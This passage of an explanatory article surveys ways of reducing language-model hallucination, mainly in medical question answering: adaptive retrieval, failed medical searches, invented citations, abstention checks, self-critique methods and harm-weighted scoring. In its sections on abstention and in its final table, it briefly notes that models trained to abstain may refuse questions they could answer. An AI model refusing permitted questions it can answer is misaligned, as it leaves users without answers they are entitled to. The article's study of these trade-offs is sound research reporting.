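| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both ways | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected 17 per cent of the answers. It made another 10 per cent wrong, usually because the retrieved passage did not contain the answer, and 24 per cent were right with or without it. A system that retrieved only when it helped would have been right 51 per cent of the time (24 + 17 + 10), compared with 41 per cent for one that always retrieved.

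Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed retrieving passages only for questions about unpopular subjects. For each kind of question, such as who directed a film, they used sample questions to find the number of page views below which retrieval helped. The system retrieved passages for subjects below that threshold and relied on the model's memory for the rest. The best version, which also used passages that GPT-3 wrote itself, reached 46.5 per cent accuracy, 5.3 points more than the best system that treated all questions alike. The rule could also halve the cost of using GPT-3, because prompts without passages are shorter.

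Page views are only a crude guide, and the threshold also has to suit the model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that popularity affected GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout differently.

Another approach is to sample several answers from the model and search for documents if the answers differ. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) tested a popularity rule with the same model and search program. The table gives accuracy, followed by the average number of searches per question.

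| When the system retrieves | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.6% (0) | 63.6% (0) |
| Always | 49.6% (1) | 61.0% (1) |
| For unpopular subjects | 49.8% (0.92) | 63.2% (0.15) |
| When sampled answers differ | 51.2% (0.58) | 64.6% (0.22) |

Checking for differences did best on both collections, but each had only 500 questions, so its lead on Natural Questions over always retrieving was just eight answers. On four other collections, both rules retrieved for at least 84 per cent of questions and saved little. More elaborate checks did no better on Natural Questions. One that compared answers in English and Chinese called the model about 29 times per question and scored 49.4 per cent.

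Stronger models gain less from a single search. In *Fast or Better?* (2025), one search raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, a small model, from 16.0 to 38.9 per cent, but raised GPT-4o's only from 52.7 to 53.9 per cent. Repeated searches, averaging 4.2 retrieval steps per question, brought GPT-4o to 59.5 per cent.

### When the search finds the wrong thing

Retrieval can't find a fact that nobody has written down. If no document gives a drug's dose for a very rare disease, a search program will still return the closest passages it has, which may be about a more common disease.

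Medical searches often fail even for questions that researchers did not choose for their rarity. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine the results for 100 patient questions and 100 exam-style cases. Only 21.8 per cent of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31 per cent of the questions none were. When GPT-4o was given these passages, the share of its responses that the experts judged factual fell from 68 to 62 per cent. The drop is only 12 responses out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about factuality, but there was no sign of improvement.

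The experts also listed the facts that a good answer to each question must contain. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B included them.

| Evidence for the essential fact | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Search found it and the model cited it | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Search found it but the model did not cite it | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Search did not find it | 46.7% | 39.4% |

When the search missed a fact, the model was less likely to mention it than with no search. It may have relied on the retrieved passages and left out things it would otherwise have said from memory.

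Kim and colleagues then rewrote the search queries using the model's reasoning about the case and trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages. This improved average accuracy over ordinary retrieval for all nine models they tested. However, the two strongest models still did no better than without retrieval.

A model can also find the right source and misreport it. Even with web search, 29 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's claims on HalluHard's medical questions had a wrong or unsupportive reference. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34 per cent of ChatGPT-5's references had fully correct publication details, but it did not check whether the studies supported the claims, so the share of useful references may be lower. Retrieval almost eliminated invented medical codes but did not ensure that models chose the right code.

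Models asked for references sometimes invent them, especially on less familiar topics, so asking for references cannot replace giving the model documents. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 4 of 68 references about major depression, 17 of 60 about binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 about body dysmorphic disorder. This fits the pattern of more errors on rare facts, though the data come from only six literature reviews.

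### Declining to answer

When retrieval can't help, a model can avoid a false answer by abstaining. In a consistency check, the model answers the same question more than once and abstains if its answers disagree. This works best when a model that lacks the relevant knowledge guesses differently each time. Two random guesses at a birthday match only about once in 365 attempts. But if a misleading surname makes a model name the same wrong city 90 per cent of the time, two answers agree on that city 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Consistency checks therefore have the same weakness as the detectors that failed when surface correlations were strong.

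Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results can be used to estimate the downside of such a check, because the difference between a model's scores with no penalty and with a penalty of 1 is its share of wrong answers. The table shows how their two-answer safeguard changed each model's results when the prompt did not mention penalties.

| Change per 100 questions (approximate) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
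|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost | 10 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| Wrong answers avoided | 19 | 30 | 32 | 10 |

The check is worthwhile for GPT-5 if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good, and for Gemini 3 Pro if it does at least half as much. The check also requires a second answer to every question.

Developers can instead train a model to abstain. They might ask it questions with known answers, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and train it on the result. The model then needs only one attempt per question, but it may also learn to refuse questions it could answer, as happened in Wang and colleagues' surname experiments.

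Badhe and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can teach models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions because it penalises errors. GPT-3 correctly answered about 19 per cent of the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions. Refusing them all would have avoided about 3,240 wrong answers but lost about 760 correct ones.

Changing the original training is a less certain option, since repeating selected examples reduced hallucination in some models and increased it in others.

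### Getting a model to check its own medical answers

Ji and colleagues proposed an early self-checking method in 2023. It has three loops:

1. The model writes background knowledge about the question. If a program gives the text a low score for factuality, the model sees the score and rewrites the text.
2. The model answers the question using that knowledge. If the answer scores poorly for consistency with the knowledge, the model rewrites it.
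3. The program checks whether the answer addresses the question. If it does not, the process starts again.

The factuality score for a passage is

log P(first token) + log P(second token | first token) + …

where P is the probability that a language model gives each token after a prompt that asks for factual knowledge and includes examples. The method therefore judges truth partly by how likely the text is, so it may favour a familiar misconception over a rarely written fact.

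Ji and colleagues compared the loops with direct answers from the same models. On questions from medical research articles, the share of sentences that human raters judged false or unverifiable fell from 8.7 to 7.4 per cent for Vicuna and from 8.1 to 6.3 per cent for ChatGPT. The method used no outside documents, so it could help a model use what it had learned but could not supply facts it had not learned.

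Newer models do not reliably benefit from self-reflection. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had two models reason step by step, then review and revise their answers up to ten times. The table shows accuracy before and after the review.

| | MedQA | HeadQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% → 88.8% | 91.4% → 90.6% | 70.8% → 69.0% |
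| GPT-4o mini | 74.8% → 76.0% | 79.1% → 79.1% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

The changes were small. GPT-4o answered about 13 more of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly, and nine fewer of the 500 PubMedQA questions. It accepted its first answer without revision more than 85 per cent of the time, and extra rounds of review did not steadily improve the results.

In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) collected 348 wrong answers that BioMistral, a medical model, had given to questions about hospital discharge summaries. In their method, a model answers a question and then looks for the most serious error in its answer. If it finds one, a program retrieves an example from the case with the most similar summary, and the model tries again. The model then compares the two answers and keeps the original if the new one seems worse.

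They tested five models on 962 questions, with GPT-4o judging the answers. On 100 answers, GPT-4o's judgements matched the majority view of three medical students 94 per cent of the time. The researchers also published results corrected for GPT-4o's errors. The table compares each model's direct answers with its answers after self-critique.

| Model | GPT-4o's judgements | Published corrected results |
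|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 53.8% → 50.8% | 48.1% → 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76.9% → 81.9% | 76.9% → 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1% → 90.1% | 92.1% → 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% → 92.6% | 91.6% → 92.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.4% → 93.4% | 96.3% → 98.0% |

The researchers report statistically significant gains for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen2.5. But the two sets of results do not fit together. The correction is

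corrected accuracy = (judged accuracy − 0.154) / (0.954 − 0.154)

which always rises when the judged accuracy rises, so it can't turn BioMistral's loss into a gain. It reproduces the published figures for the direct answers but not for self-critique. For example, DeepSeek's 81.9 per cent should become 83.1 per cent, not 85.9. Both sets show improvements for the other four models, so self-critique probably helped them, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

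Liao and colleagues also compared their method with prompts that included correct examples, incorrect examples or both, and with two kinds of step-by-step reasoning. Examples alone helped little or not at all, so the critique seems to matter more. Qwen3 did slightly better with ordinary reasoning (94.3 per cent) than with self-critique. The full process took roughly three times as long as a direct answer. Because every question came with the patient's records, the test measured how well models used the information they were given, not whether they knew rare facts.

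In *Faithful Medical Dialogue Generation Using Homo-Heterogeneous Exemplar-based In-Context Knowledge Grounding* (LREC 2026), Priya, Goyal and Ekbal give a language model both relevant medical knowledge and example dialogues. Their system retrieves the knowledge from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of linked medical vocabularies, and selects examples that resemble the current dialogue in both conversation and medical content. If a patient reports a rash after starting a drug, the system might supply information about the drug and a similar conversation in which a doctor asks when the rash began.

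Priya and colleagues report that this approach reduced hallucination in several models on two collections of medical dialogues, as measured by automatic and human evaluation. It could address both missing knowledge and a poor choice of reply, and it doesn't require retraining. But it depends on finding relevant knowledge, and a dialogue that resembles the current one may be a poor guide to an atypical patient.

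### Measuring harm as well as error

A lower hallucination rate does not necessarily make a medical system safer. Suppose two chatbots have the same hallucination rate, but one gives the wrong year for the discovery of insulin while the other tells patients to take double their dose. Only the second chatbot's errors are likely to injure someone.

Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a score based on wording that could cause harm if a patient acted on it. It covers instructions about treatment, warnings against a drug or action, doses, statements about urgency, high-risk drugs and overconfident claims. Each phrase has a weight chosen by hand, and the score is

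total weight of the phrases present / (1 + log(1 + number of tokens))

The denominator keeps long answers from scoring high just because they contain more words. A separate measure compares the question's meaning with the answer's to identify risky advice that has little to do with what the patient asked.

Doshi acknowledges that the score does not establish that advice is wrong. Suppose a 20-token answer tells a patient who is having a heart attack to go to the emergency room. If that phrase has a weight of 2, the answer scores 2/(1 + log 21), or about 0.49. An answer that calls the pain "probably indigestion" is far more dangerous, but it might contain none of the listed phrases and score zero.

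Doshi tested three small Flan-T5 models on 200 invented patient questions. The largest used urgent language in 33.5 per cent of its answers, compared with 2 per cent for the middle-sized one. Some of the questions described possible emergencies, such as chest tightness with shortness of breath, so the largest model may have been giving better advice.

Expert reviewers can judge correctness and harm together. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, reviewers examined 245 statements from a cancer-care system and rated 223 correct, 16 incorrect and six potentially harmful. Expert review takes much more work than searching for phrases, but it separates dangerous advice from harmless mistakes and justified warnings.

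### Why bigger, more medical or slower models don't always help

Larger models improve mostly on popular subjects, and because they recognise more names, they may also guess more often.

Medical training gives a model relevant text, but the format of that text also matters. Ji and colleagues found irrelevant content and nonexistent references in medically trained models' open-ended answers. MedAlpaca, which was trained on instructions and medical dialogues, did better on most measures than Robin-medical, which was not trained in that format. In the Med-HEAL test, BioMistral often could not follow the instruction to criticise its answer, and long patient records left little room for the instructions and examples.

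Longer reasoning can help a model recall stored facts, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. Its effect also varies between models. In Liao and colleagues' tests, asking the models to extract evidence before answering lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 89.1 to 86.5 per cent but raised Qwen3's from 92.4 to 93.7 per cent.

The table matches the main causes of error with the remedies that address them.

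| Cause | Remedy | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Retrieval | Raised GPT-3's accuracy on PopQA by about 7 points | The fact may be unpublished, or the search may miss it |
| The model stored the fact but can't recall it | Reasoning before answering | Raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts from little-read pages from 63% to 83% | The model may invent related facts along the way |
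| The model guesses when unsure | Consistency checks or training to abstain | A consistency check cost GPT-5 about 7 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 30 wrong ones | Refusals also remove correct answers about rare facts |
| A common association suggests the wrong answer | Putting the decisive facts in the prompt | Nearly eliminated errors when two strong models had to choose between similar scientists | Someone must know which facts are decisive, and consistency checks often miss the error |
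| The user states something false | A warning that the information may be wrong | Reduced acceptance of invented medical details from 66% to 44% | Instructions to be suspicious can make models correct patients who are right |
| The model misuses information in a patient's records | Self-critique | Significant gains reported for three of five models, at about three times the running time | The model may approve its own mistake, and the size of the gains is uncertain |
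| Developers can't tell dangerous errors from trivial ones | Expert ratings of correctness and harm | Reviewers rated 6 of 245 statements from a cancer-care system potentially harmful | Expert review is slow, and automatic scores for risky wording don't check whether advice is right |
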